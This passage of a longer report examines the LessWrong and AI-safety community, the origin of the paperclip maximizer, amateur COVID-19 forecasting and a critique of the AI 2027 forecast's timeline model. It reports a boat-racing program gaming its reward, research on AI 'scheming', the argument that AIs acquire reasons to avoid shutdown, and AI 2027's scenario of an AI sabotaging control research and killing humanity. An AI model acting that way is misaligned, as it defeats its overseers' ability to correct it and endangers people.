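The idea of a powerful AI with a badly chosen goal appears in most of these places. Bostrom's 2002 example of an AI that turns the solar system into a calculating machine closely resembles an earlier one in *Creating Friendly AI*, from a section called "The Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe". Beard and Torres describe Bostrom as echoing Yudkowsky's ideas. The example may not have been Yudkowsky's own, since a standard AI textbook credits a version of it to Minsky.

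The better-known version replaces the mathematics with paperclips. In a post to the Extropians on 11 March 2003, Yudkowsky mentioned an AI devoted to making an infinite number of them. That summer, Bostrom presented "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" at a conference in Germany. In the paper, programmers mistakenly give a superintelligence the main goal of making paperclips, so it turns first the Earth and then parts of space into factories. Bostrom must have written the paper some time before the conference, so it is not clear who thought of paperclips first. In 2023 Yudkowsky offered $200 to anyone who could find an earlier post of his.

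The community's own reference pages do not settle who came up with the paperclip maximizer. An old version of Alignment Forum's *Paperclip maximizer* credited conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom around 2003, but an editor changed this to credit Yudkowsky alone. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* adds that many people have misunderstood the story. Yudkowsky has since said he meant an AI that ends up with a strange goal even though its makers tried to give it a different one, while most readers take the story to be about people giving an AI the wrong goal. More careful instructions might solve the problem most readers have in mind, but would not solve the one Yudkowsky meant.

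Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) put the argument in a form that academics could cite. He separated two claims. The first is that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal. The second is that many different goals give a machine the same reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Sam Altman recommended the book in early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI. The paperclip example reached a much wider public in 2017 through a browser game in which the player runs an ever more efficient paperclip factory. Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips* used the game to introduce readers to Bostrom's 2003 paper.

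By then researchers had seen a harmless version of the problem in a real system. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and keep hitting the same targets, and it outscored human players without finishing the race.

The link to the AI companies was also personal. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, had argued with Yudkowsky two years earlier in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Yudkowsky wanted to know how to make an AI safe before anyone built a powerful one. Legg thought this would take longer than building the AI, so someone else would build it first and the careful group would have no influence. He preferred a machine that would "only probably kill us" to one whose makers had never considered safety, and he wanted to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI"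 (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). Another commenter replied that going faster is pointless unless you know your plan leads to a good outcome.

They disagreed about whether someone else would go ahead anyway and whether partial safety work helps much. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes company leaders who warn of catastrophe and then argue that they must build the technology before less responsible people do. Yudkowsky's 1999 plan relied on similar reasoning, except that the race was against nanotechnology. The online writers had thus given the companies reasons both to worry about AI and to build it quickly.

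### What LessWrong's users write about

LessWrong had existed for 13 years when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and gave the public an AI system to try for themselves. Researchers tested whether the release changed what the forum's users wrote about AI risk. They collected 901 posts tagged "ai-risk" or "alignment", written by 454 authors in the year before the release and the year after it, and analysed 884 of them.

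The team read a sample of posts and identified two ways of writing about the danger. Abstract posts deal with future machines that pursue their own goals, and are usually based on general principles. Tangible posts deal with what people could do with existing systems, such as writing malicious software, and rely more on experiments. According to one tangible post, removing the safety training from an AI model cost less than $200.

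The team then wrote 32 sample sentences for each type. One abstract example was "Nanobots could disassemble all matter on Earth to create paperclips". A program converted the posts and sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then assigned each post to the type whose sentences were more similar to it. In a test on 40 posts, the program agreed with the joint verdict of three human readers 85% of the time. The readers, working separately, had agreed with one another about 80% of the time, so the categories themselves are not clearly separated.

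The share of tangible posts rose from 28.5% before ChatGPT to 39.5% afterwards, so about 60% were still abstract. The team preferred a more cautious measure, which places posts on a scale from abstract to tangible and leaves out the least certain cases. On that measure, the shift was 0.41 standard deviations. The team calls this medium to large, but by the usual convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Newcomers drawn in by ChatGPT could have produced the shift without any older member changing subject. The shift after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 was smaller, at 0.29, and lost statistical significance when the team kept only the clearest posts. The two effects are hard to separate because every post written after GPT-4 was also written after ChatGPT.

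The team also concluded that most authors write about all kinds of risk, and that the forum has not split into two camps. They found that 94% of authors appeared in both categories when they included uncertain cases, but only 2.3% when they counted only the clearest ones. The first measure probably counted mixed posts under both headings, because the program labelled fewer than 350 posts as tangible, too few for 94% of the 454 authors to have written one each. The second figure is low partly because many authors wrote only one or two posts. It seems safe to say that posts often mix the two kinds of risk, but the evidence that individual authors move between them is weaker.

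### Unusual values

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticised the field while working as researchers at the existential-risk institutes in Oxford and Cambridge. They argue that its founders built it on a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism is the view that people should create as much well-being as possible, including by bringing more happy people into existence. Strong longtermism holds that in some situations the best choice is the one with the best effects on the far future.

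Few people hold all three views. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. In LessWrong's 2023 survey, which only 558 people answered, 89% of respondents were recorded as male at birth and the median age was 29.

Cremer and Kemp accept that an unusual view can be correct, but they object to relying on it alone in decisions that affect everyone. They also show how it shapes the definition of existential risk. If the worst outcome is failing to reach the highest possible level of technology, then a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology counts as an existential catastrophe, along with extinction in a nuclear war. They want researchers to study how humanity might die out separately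 from what sort of future it should have, and they want the public to have more say over policy.

This criticism weakens the case for the field's priorities more than it weakens the argument about AI. People who are not transhumanists also object to being killed by a machine, as Yudkowsky realised when he thought about his funder. Cremer and Kemp themselves say that other moral theories give reasons to care about extinction. Unusual values matter more in deciding how much money to take from other causes, or how much danger to accept for the sake of a technological future.

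### A closed circle

Other critics focus on how the field checks its work. In 2023, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote a LessWrong post about why safety researchers outside universities seldom publish in the usual machine-learning venues. According to Transformer, the researchers told him that the people they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they were busy and nobody wanted to do it. Krueger also warned that some established academics saw LessWrong users as very overconfident beginners.

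Transformer describes a community in which researchers, funders and company staff are often friends, housemates or couples, and many live in London or around San Francisco. Much of the community's funding comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

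This closeness seems to affect the research. Many newcomers have gone into mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do. Academics who study language processing complain that some of these newcomers ignore earlier work and rediscover existing methods. Another group of researchers has compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly works against its makers, with the ape-language experiments of about fifty years ago. They take the danger seriously but fear that a small set of authors who already expect scheming will read too much into ambiguous behaviour.

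People in the field defend posting their work on forums. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a long time when new AI models appear so often. Peer review in computer science also has problems, and some overworked reviewers now hand the job to ChatGPT. Work on the forums is free to read and often gets detailed comments within days. The community also had few academics to turn to at first. Krueger says that until quite recently most of them dismissed the subject as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

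Academic neglect is a good explanation for how the field began, but a weaker one for how it works now. Saphra calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" among students, and applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, have risen about twentyfold in three years. Speed justifies posting a result before peer review, as most machine-learning researchers do, but not skipping review altogether. Openness helps only if people with different knowledge read the work and authors listen to them. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting a team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than "a random person from the internet".

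Moving the research into AI companies does not solve the problem either. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers before publication, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look rather than whether it was right. Another former researcher there said that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers.

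## Self-taught analysts in the COVID-19 pandemic

Nobody can check most warnings about existential risk against events, because the disasters have not happened. COVID-19 was not an existential risk, but in early 2020 many people with no training in epidemiology made public, dated claims about it, and within weeks anyone could see how those claims were turning out. Some of these people also write about AI, and their admirers treat the pandemic as a reason to trust them on that too. Matt Shumer's viral essay revived the comparison between the pandemic and AI in 2026.

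### Pueyo's article

On 10 March 2020 Tomas Pueyo published "Coronavirus: Why You Must Act Now" on Medium, a website where anyone can post. Pueyo was vice president of growth at Course Hero, an online learning company, and had no medical or scientific credentials. The article had more than 6,000 words and 23 charts. Pearce notes in *What does Covid-19 mean for expertise?* that Pueyo's earlier posts were about subjects such as storytelling in a Star Wars film and a horoscope app. By Pueyo's own count, the article got 40 million views in nine days. According to Stanford GSB (2020), the business school where he had studied, he wrote it for politicians, community leaders and business leaders.

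Pueyo told MIT Technology Review, in *How to make sense of all the information about coronavirus* (2020), that he had started by posting data on Facebook, where people kept asking practical questions, such as when a business should send its staff home. He wrote the article alone to sum up two weeks of those posts. He thought two earlier jobs had prepared him. He had built Facebook apps that reached 20 million users, so he had seen growth of 5% to 10% a day. He had also advised on company takeovers, where he had three or four weeks to understand an industry from data that the other side might be distorting.

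### Working back from one death

In March 2020, official case counts covered only people who had taken a test, and tests were scarce. Deaths were harder to miss, so Pueyo used them to estimate how many people had the virus.

Suppose a city reports its first death. If the virus kills 1% of the people it infects, one death suggests about 100 infections. But the person who died caught the virus about 17 days earlier, so the figure of 100 describes the city as it was then. If cases double about every six days, there has since been time for nearly three doublings:

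infections now ≈ (deaths ÷ fatality rate) × 2^(days from infection to death ÷ doubling time)

= (1 ÷ 0.01) × 2^(17 ÷ 6) ≈ 100 × 7.1 ≈ 710

Rounding up to three doublings gives 800. A mayor who knew of one death and a few confirmed cases should therefore have planned for 700 or 800 infections.

The reasoning is sound, but the answer depends heavily on the inputs. Halving the fatality rate doubles the estimate, to about 1,400. The doubling time matters much more because it is in the exponent. If cases doubled every three days, the same death would imply about 5,000 infections. An estimate based on a single death also depends on luck. At a fatality rate of 1%, there is roughly a one in ten chance that the first death comes among the first ten or so people infected, and a similar chance that it comes only after the first 230. The method was good enough to show that official counts were far too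 low, which was what mattered to a mayor, but too imprecise to measure the gap.

The article's key claim came from a separate model, loosely based on Hubei, the Chinese province where the outbreak began. Pueyo calculated that delaying a lockdown by one day would increase total cases by 40%. A day's delay adds roughly one day's growth, so 40% implies that cases were doubling about every two days. Doubling every six days would mean growth of about 12% a day. Each rate might suit some place at some time, but a reader could not sensibly apply both to the same city. Pueyo said he included his data and sources so that people could challenge him, though Pearce points out that he did not publish the model's methods and code.

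### What held up, and what specialists thought

The day before the article appeared, the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, had rejected stricter measures and recommended hand-washing. On 12 March Channel 4 News interviewed Pueyo alongside John Edmunds, an epidemiologist on SAGE, the committee of scientists advising the British government. When Edmunds talked about achieving herd immunity, the point at which enough people are immune for an epidemic to die down, Pueyo put his hands over his face. Many viewers asked why he was on the programme. Members of SAGE, including Edmunds, later said that herd immunity had never been the aim. But government advisers also later said that the delay in locking down had caused many deaths, and Pearce concludes that events proved Pueyo's argument broadly right.

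Other specialists had mixed feelings. Vincent Racaniello, a virologist at Columbia University, told BuzzFeed News (*I'm Not An Epidemiologist But…*, 2020) that the information on social media was "mostly garbage", but that people were learning from those conversations to stay away from each other, because the federal government was giving them so little guidance. Pueyo published a page of endorsements from people in the field, though he had collected them himself, and a marketing firm was promoting his article to journalists. He accepted at least one correction. He had suggested that the virus was mutating very fast, and critics explained that this did not mean a new strain would need a different immune response.

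Pueyo defended publishing quickly, telling BuzzFeed News that "you make decisions first and then you correct later". Carl Sagan had said something similar about nuclear winter. The argument is stronger for an epidemic, because anyone can calculate the harm from a week's delay. But it works only if the corrections reach the people who read the first version.

Pueyo's forecasts were less reliable than his main argument. On 3 April he told MIT Technology Review that the United States would have at least 50,000 deaths that year if everything went perfectly, and that 100,000 to 200,000 sounded reasonable if the country took strict measures. The total by the end of the year was about 353,000. If the virus were left to spread, he estimated 500,000 to over 10 million American deaths. A 1% fatality rate could not produce 10 million deaths even if every American caught the virus, so the top of his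 range must assume something much worse, such as hospitals collapsing. His next article, *Coronavirus: The Hammer and the Dance*, argued that the strongest measures need last only a few weeks, followed by milder restrictions until there was a treatment or a vaccine. Many places did alternate between the two, but for far longer than most readers of "a few weeks" would have imagined.

Aaron Ginn, another amateur who worked in technology and had similar qualifications, reached the opposite conclusion. He argued in a long Medium article that governments were overreacting, and cited his experience in "understanding virality, how things grow, and data". Medium removed the article as misinformation. Both writers were confident, presented charts and knew about viral growth, so readers in March could not use those traits to decide which one to believe. Comparing the arguments would have taken some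 of the expertise that both writers lacked.

### LessWrong's claim to have seen it early

Italy was already in lockdown when Pueyo published. Some LessWrong users claim that their community recognised the danger well before most people did, and that this shows the value of the habits of thought the forum teaches.

The post they cite most is *Seeing the Smoke* (2020), which Jacob Falkovich published on his blog, Putanumonit, on 27 February and on LessWrong the next day. The title refers to an experiment from the 1960s. People sitting alone in a room that fills with smoke soon leave, but most stay if two other people there seem unworried. Falkovich thought people were responding to the virus in the same way, and offered to be the first to stand up. He had already stocked up on a month's necessities and sold 10% of his shares, the latter after Yudkowsky asked on 17 February how markets should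 react to an obvious looming pandemic. He admitted he had no expertise or special information. He said he was submitting his answer "for reality to grade", and credited rationality with teaching him to react.

In December 2025 a critic did some of that grading by going through LessWrong's posts in date order and comparing them with what everyone else was doing. The critic concluded that the early warning was a myth. These are the main dates on both sides, including some that other people raised in reply:

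| Date in 2020 | LessWrong and related groups | Officials, press and public |
|---|---|---|
| 24–28 January | A post on the Effective Altruism Forum gives a chance above 2% of more than 50 million deaths within a year | 37% of Americans tell pollsters they are very concerned about the virus spreading in the US; 16% of Canadians see a threat to themselves and their family |
| 31 January | | The US declares a public health emergency and restricts travel from China |
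| 2–5 February | LessWrong's second post tagged "covid-19" appears on the 5th | The New York Times reports that many leading experts expect a pandemic |
| 25 February | LessWrong users discuss when to cancel a workshop; the top answer relies on official guidance | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) warns that disruption to daily life "may be severe"; San Francisco declares an emergency |
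| 26 February | | Canada's health minister advises people to stockpile food and medication |
| 28 February | "Seeing the Smoke" appears on LessWrong | |

LessWrong's first tagged post came from a self-described prepper who was cautious and recommended vitamins. Members began posting much more often and with much more alarm in early March, when shoppers were already emptying supermarket shelves. A reader who followed the CDC would have heard an urgent warning three days before Falkovich's post reached the forum.

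Individual specialists had spoken publicly even earlier. In *It's time for a 'no regrets' approach to coronavirus*, published in The Washington Post on 4 February, Konyndyk (2020) wrote that many public health experts wanted a change of focus because the virus was spreading so widely. Michael Osterholm, director of the infectious-disease centre CIDRAP, explained in The New York Times on 24 February that people could pass the virus on before they had symptoms, or without ever having any (CIDRAP, 2020).

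### The defence

One reply from LessWrong's defenders was that the critic had looked in too few places. *Concerning the Recent 2019-Novel Coronavirus Outbreak*, the post in the first row of the table, came out on 26 January, though its writer had spent only several hours on research. *What we do and don't know about the 2019-nCoV coronavirus*, a podcast episode from the effective altruism careers group 80,000 Hours, followed on 3 February. These are better evidence of early concern than anything on LessWrong itself. They show that some people in the wider network were alert to the virus in January, but so were many people outside it.

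The January polls are also weaker evidence than they appear. In the American poll, many people said they were worried about Ebola and Zika too, although fewer than for the new virus, and telling a pollster that you are very concerned requires no action. Some defenders therefore argued instead that LessWrong users may not have been the first to mention a pandemic but were unusually willing to act on a small chance of disaster. Their favourite example is the user Wei Dai, who reported a 700% return from betting on a market crash. But people who lost money on such bets had little reason to post about it, and the tip was hard to use. Another user sold shares the morning after reading Dai's comment, bought them back the following Monday and made about 3%.

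The most candid defender of LessWrong lived in Massachusetts and had known from reading the forum that ordinary life was about to stop, weeks before friends and colleagues accepted it. Days before schools closed, a relative insisted that they could not possibly do so. The defender conceded that the forum had done no better than many virologists or preppers, and made only the fair but much smaller claim that it had beaten the low standard set by the general public. The critic replied that millions of people who had never heard of LessWrong could tell the same story.

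Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, later credited "Seeing the Smoke" with helping to convince him that policy had to change. If so, the blog post reached the centre of government, which few outsiders' writing does. Its effect on policy is harder to establish. Britain advised people to avoid non-essential contact on 16 March and announced a lockdown on 23 March, after more than 200 scientists had signed an open letter asking for tougher measures. Cummings was also already reading rationalist blogs, and other people may have given the same warning earlier without reaching anyone so powerful.

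A LessWrong member who later reviewed the post largely agreed with the critic. The reviewer went through The New York Times for February and found 85 articles about the virus in the first week. Only two seemed crucial in hindsight, one on whether people without symptoms could spread the virus and the other on the likelihood of a pandemic, and they were easy to miss among the rest. By the end of the month the newspaper openly expected a pandemic, and the reviewer judged that *Seeing the Smoke* (Falkovich, 2020) was roughly in line with its coverage. The reviewer described Falkovich as "seeing the fire and choking on the smoke" rather than seeing the smoke, and thought the post was valuable mainly for telling its own community what to do.

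Even that community was divided. In the comments, one user predicted that overreaction would do more harm than the virus, and another wanted "less and not more permission" to panic. A third noted that the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 19% chance of the virus spreading to billions of people, and called the moment a test run for how people would feel during a genuine existential risk.

In April 2020, Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher with a medical background who was active in effective altruism, said that many people in the movement had been "comfortably ahead of the curve" compared with other non-experts. He was much harsher about what they did next, saying that they spent time rediscovering ideas found in most epidemiology textbooks and attacked British policy without dealing with the questions that SAGE had been discussing weeks before. When they were right, he said, it was in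 the way a stopped clock is right.

### Experts and contrarians

Other independent blogs show how remembering only the early warnings can make bloggers seem better at judging the pandemic than they were. In late January, *Coronavirus Not Looking Good* (2020), on the finance and economics blog Naked Capitalism, gave estimates that each infected person was infecting between 2.6 and 2.9 others. On 29 January, Our Finite World's *It Is Easy to Overreact to the Chinese Coronavirus* (2020) argued that money spent on containment would be largely wasted. Both bloggers wrote early and without an institution behind them.

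On 4 February 2020 a friend asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson how worried to be about the virus. Within two minutes he answered that it was worth watching but that ordinary flu was a much greater risk. By late March both of the friend's parents had COVID-19. In *On "armchair epidemiology"* (2020), Aaronson apologised and wrote the reply he wished he had sent, telling the friend to ignore official reassurance and listen to contrarians such as Hanson and Yudkowsky. A commenter asked how many unreliable people had been wrong, since one can always find someone whose last guess was lucky. Aaronson answered that contrarians who had been wrong should lose credit, but he did not count them. He also said that many epidemiologists and virologists had been right very early but were seldom in charge. His complaint was therefore mainly about health agencies, and advice to trust the right experts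 would have served his friend as well as advice to trust the contrarians.

Boaz Barak replied on Windows on Theory, a blog about theoretical computer science. He had often seen clever people from other fields taken in by bad proofs in his own, and expected a well-presented mistake in epidemiology to fool him just as easily. He wanted outsiders to explain and pass on specialists' work instead of producing their own policies, but he didn't object to people stocking up or staying at home to be safe. That distinction supports Falkovich's case, because buying $100 worth of dry food and disinfectant wipes makes sense even if a pandemic is fairly unlikely. If the buyer is wrong, nobody is hurt much, whereas a mistaken public policy can hurt millions.

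Barak then tested the argument against tweets from the time. The columnist Ross Douthat had written that until mid-March people were better off trusting anonymous alarmists on Twitter than public health officials. Windows on Theory compares tweets from 1 January to 14 February by infectious-disease researchers at Imperial College London, by Hanson and by Douthat. The Imperial group tweeted about the outbreak before 20 January, when China confirmed that the virus passed between people. On 25 January it estimated that each case led to 2.6 more, and in early February it published estimates of the death rate. Hanson first mentioned the virus in late January and correctly predicted in February that it would spread widely, but Barak found nothing in his tweets up to 13 February that experts had not already provided. On 14 February Hanson proposed deliberately infecting volunteers. Douthat did not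 tweet about the virus during this period.

The comparison is small, and Barak admitted that he had cut it short for lack of time. It also doesn't quite answer Douthat's complaint about official pronouncements, because Barak chose a university research group. But it does undermine the idea that nobody with expertise was giving a clear warning, and anyone on Twitter could have followed Imperial as easily as Hanson.

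### Twenty scored predictions

Scott Alexander had been cautious in public. On 2 March, in Slate Star Codex's *Coronavirus* (2020), he referred readers to "Seeing the Smoke" for reasons to prepare but asked them not to let his post overrule government agencies. In April he published predictions with probabilities. Two other LessWrong users, Zvi Mowshowitz and someone writing as Bucky, gave their own probabilities for the same 20 questions. Mowshowitz, a former professional trader and sports gambler, saw Alexander's answers before giving his own, but Bucky did not.

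Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that Mowshowitz came first, with a score just above zero after a last-minute rule change. Alexander came second and Bucky third, both with scores below zero, which is less than they would have earned by answering 50% to every question. The scoring rule penalized confident mistakes heavily, and perfect foresight would have earned about 14 points.

Ten of the 20 events happened. American deaths passed 100,000 and 300,000 but stayed far below 3 million. A vaccine reached more than 10,000 people in rich countries by the end of the year, and a severe second wave arrived in the autumn. China officially reported 95,963 cases, just short of the 100,000 in the question. All three shared the worst mistakes. Each gave at least an 80% chance that the presidential election would have a clear winner within a day, and about a 90% chance that lockdowns would be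 over by November.

The low scores are limited evidence of poor judgment about the pandemic, because several questions were about the election or Alexander's own life. He did best of the three on the biological questions, as one might expect from a doctor. He also had to decide some unclear cases himself. He counted the San Francisco Bay Area as still locked down in November, although the rules had loosened in between, and the other two thought the lockdown questions were ambiguous. No epidemiologists answered the same list, so we can't tell from the contest whether specialists would have done better. Still, three careful, numerate people from this community, writing when the pandemic was already common knowledge, were badly overconfident about how it would unfold. They also published the evidence of this, which few newspaper columnists or officials did.

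### How much of the claim survives

Some rationalists and effective altruists took the virus seriously weeks before most people they knew, and a few acted on it. But alarm became widespread on LessWrong as a whole only after warnings from specialists, the press and the CDC, at about the same time as the panic buying. The claim that rationality training explains these individuals' early response has the least support. Testing it would require comparing them with similar people who had never read the forum, such as computer science students, and nobody seems to have done this.

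A reader of Falkovich's blog suggested a simpler explanation. The arithmetic was easy, and in classic conformity experiments people find it much easier to disagree with a group once they have a single ally. LessWrong gave its users plenty of allies, so worrying about a virus in February did not feel strange. A community like that makes it easier to act on a warning, whether the warning is real or false.

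## AI 2027 and the blogger who checked its model

A forecast about superintelligence may take years to test, whereas amateur forecasts about the pandemic were tested within weeks. But readers can check a forecast's calculations as soon as they are published. Five people put AI 2027, a scenario about superintelligence, on their own website on 3 April 2025. In June a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long criticism of the mathematics behind its dates, and the team paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes.

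### The story and its authors

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows an invented company called OpenBrain. Its AI agents are clumsy in mid-2025, but by early 2026 they make its software research 50% faster. In early 2027 they can do almost all of its programming, and China steals the leading model. The AI then improves itself so quickly that it becomes superintelligent within a year. Staff notice signs that it is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control, somebody leaks a memo to The New York Times, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

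The story has two endings. In the "race" ending the company carries on. The AI gives its successors its own goals, builds an economy of robots, and in 2030 kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending the company switches to a safer design, which works, although nobody had time to confirm beforehand that it would. Eli Lifland, one of the five, recalled in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the team had tried to write a hopeful ending that depended less on luck, but could not make the international politics believable. They also worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were.

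The authors had different ties to institutions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, had been a researcher at OpenAI. Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at RAND, a research institute. Thomas Larsen had worked at Yudkowsky's institute and founded a group called the Center for AI Policy. These three worked on the scenario full time. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, helped part time, and Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite the drafts. According to the website, the fun parts are Alexander's and the boring parts are everyone else's. More than 100 people gave the team feedback before publication, but none of them could insist on a change.

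The title caused trouble from the start, because 2027 was the year the authors thought most likely, while their medians were later. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, and spreads the rest over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total passes 50%. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post from the team's own organisation, the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) had already moved from 2027 to 2028 two months before AI 2027 came out, and Lifland's was 2031. The team kept the earlier date in the story partly because moving everything by a year would have taken a lot of rewriting.

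When the team published later medians the following winter, The Guardian, The Independent and other newspapers compared them with the year the team had previously considered most likely, which exaggerated the change. The mistake was easy to make because the title, AI 2027, used the earliest of the team's numbers.

The detail also makes the story less likely to come true as written. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of AI forecasts, made this objection in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* soon after AI 2027 came out, arguing that each passage is less likely than the one before. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole story has about an 11% chance. Lifland accepts this, and recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI develops in the story. But he pointed out that a writer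 who always picks the most likely event will also mislead readers. An upheaval with a 3% chance each month would never appear in such a story, although the chance of at least one in two years is about 52%.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

People took AI 2027 seriously partly because Kokotajlo had written a similar forecast before. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he posted "What 2026 Looks Like" on LessWrong. His median estimate for the arrival of AGI at the time was about 2029.

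The AI 2027 website lists four things he predicted correctly. Three are technical: AI models that write out their reasoning step by step, developers using more computing power on each answer to improve it, and training runs that cost $100 million. The fourth, sweeping export controls on AI chips, is political. It is perhaps the most impressive, because nobody could have predicted it by extending a trend in computing.

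The website also says that he got many things wrong but doesn't list them, so readers can't calculate his success rate from it. His four successful predictions are specific, and he published them early enough that luck is unlikely to explain them all. They are a good reason to read his next scenario, but they don't show whether its calculations are correct.

### How the model produced its dates

The team published five research supplements alongside the story. In one of them, *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to estimate when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder". They meant an AI that could do all the coding in AI research so cheaply that the company could run 30 copies for every human research engineer, each working 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Nikola Jurkovic was at Harvard and worked part time at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems.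 Forecasters from the company FutureSearch also contributed.

The simpler of their two methods relies on a measurement by METR called the time horizon. If an AI has a time horizon of one hour at 80% reliability, it succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In March 2025 the figure for a leading model was 15 minutes. The method goes from there to a date in six steps:

1. Choose the time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's middle estimate was 10 years of work, while Jurkovic's was about six weeks.
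2. Estimate how long the horizon takes to double. They chose 4.5 months, between METR's long-term figure of seven months and faster recent ones.
3. Decide whether that pace will last. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more.
4. Add about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtract about one because companies have better models than the ones they have released.
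5. Shorten the result, because AI will itself speed up AI research along the way.
6. Repeat the calculation many times with values drawn at random from a range around each estimate, which gives a spread of possible dates.

The choice of curve in the third step moves the date by three years, before the later steps have any effect. A working year is 2,000 hours, so going from 15 minutes to 10 years of work means multiplying the horizon by 80,000, which takes about 16.3 doublings. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, they take 73 months and end in April 2031. If the first takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, they take 37 months and end in April 2028.

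Lifland preferred the second, more complicated method. It starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks, then adds time for the added difficulties of real work, such as huge codebases and vague instructions. Lifland's middle estimates for these difficulties total about 42 months at the 2024 rate of progress. The method then shortens that time to account for the expected help from AI.

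His median was 2027 by the first method and 2028 by the second. His overall forecast was 2030, because he allowed that both models might be wrong.

### Infinitely many doublings

titotal is a computational physicist who claims only some familiarity with AI, and who had meant to ignore AI 2027 and wait for it to fail. Then a video about it got millions of views. The model's code was only about 300 lines long, so titotal read it, in spare time, and wrote a critique nearly as long as the supplement.

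The main objection was to the curve on which every doubling takes 10% less time. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. The times shrink fast enough to have a finite total, even if there are infinitely many of them:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

On this curve, AI can do tasks of any length by December 2028, 45 months after March 2025. The starting point does not appear in the formula, so a far less capable AI would reach that point on the same day. The table shows how long it takes to reach Lifland's target of 10 years of work from three different starting points, not counting any help from AI.

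| Time horizon at the start | Months needed if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Months needed if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 | 37 |
| 1 second | 117 | 42 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 | 45 |

An AI that can only manage 15-nanosecond tasks can do nothing useful, yet on the faster curve it is only eight months behind one that can manage 15-minute tasks. A Reddit user had already run the full simulation with the 15-nanosecond starting point, and superhuman coders were still most likely to arrive in mid-2026.

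The reply was that the model was never meant for such an AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, agreed that the experiment had found a flaw, but argued that progress would start to accelerate only once AIs could handle tasks lasting several minutes. Lifland said that anyone who lowers the starting point should also lower the chance of the faster curve. This answers the objection about nanoseconds, but the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last is harder to defend. An AI starting at 15 minutes would reach Lifland's target in 51 months (June 2029) if each doubling took 5% less time, and in 28 months (July 2027) if each took 15% less. The supplement gave little reason for choosing 10% over either figure. The simulation did not vary the 10%, and it also fixed the starting horizon at exactly 15 minutes, although METR had published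 that number with a margin of error.

AI 2027 gave some reasons for expecting progress to speed up. One was that, for people, going from one-month to two-month projects seems a smaller leap than going from one-day to two-day projects. titotal doubted that this applies to AI, which learns from examples, because there are far fewer examples of long projects than of short ones. AI 2027 also argued that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this was evidence against a speed-up, because shorter delays make recent progress look faster than it was. AI 2027 dropped that argument.

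METR's chart had only 11 points, too few to settle the matter. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and both matched the past almost equally well. One reached infinity before 2030, while the other gave a time horizon of a few months by then. titotal then drew six possible futures, each with some support from the data. In the fastest, superhuman coders arrived in 2026, and in the slowest they never arrived. METR's own steady trend reached Jurkovic's target in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035.

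Zvi Mowshowitz replied, correctly, that the authors were using much more than 11 data points. But most of the rest was their own judgement, and titotal's complaint was that the graphs and simulations made that judgement look like the result of data analysis.

### Problems in the code and the graph

titotal also found places where the supplement gave the wrong impression of what the code did. The authors had fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores and concluded that AI would match the best humans in 2026. The simulation did not use that result. It used dates that Lifland and Jurkovic had chosen themselves, with the curve as one consideration. titotal at first called this a falsehood, then found the chosen dates in one of the supplement's tables and apologised.

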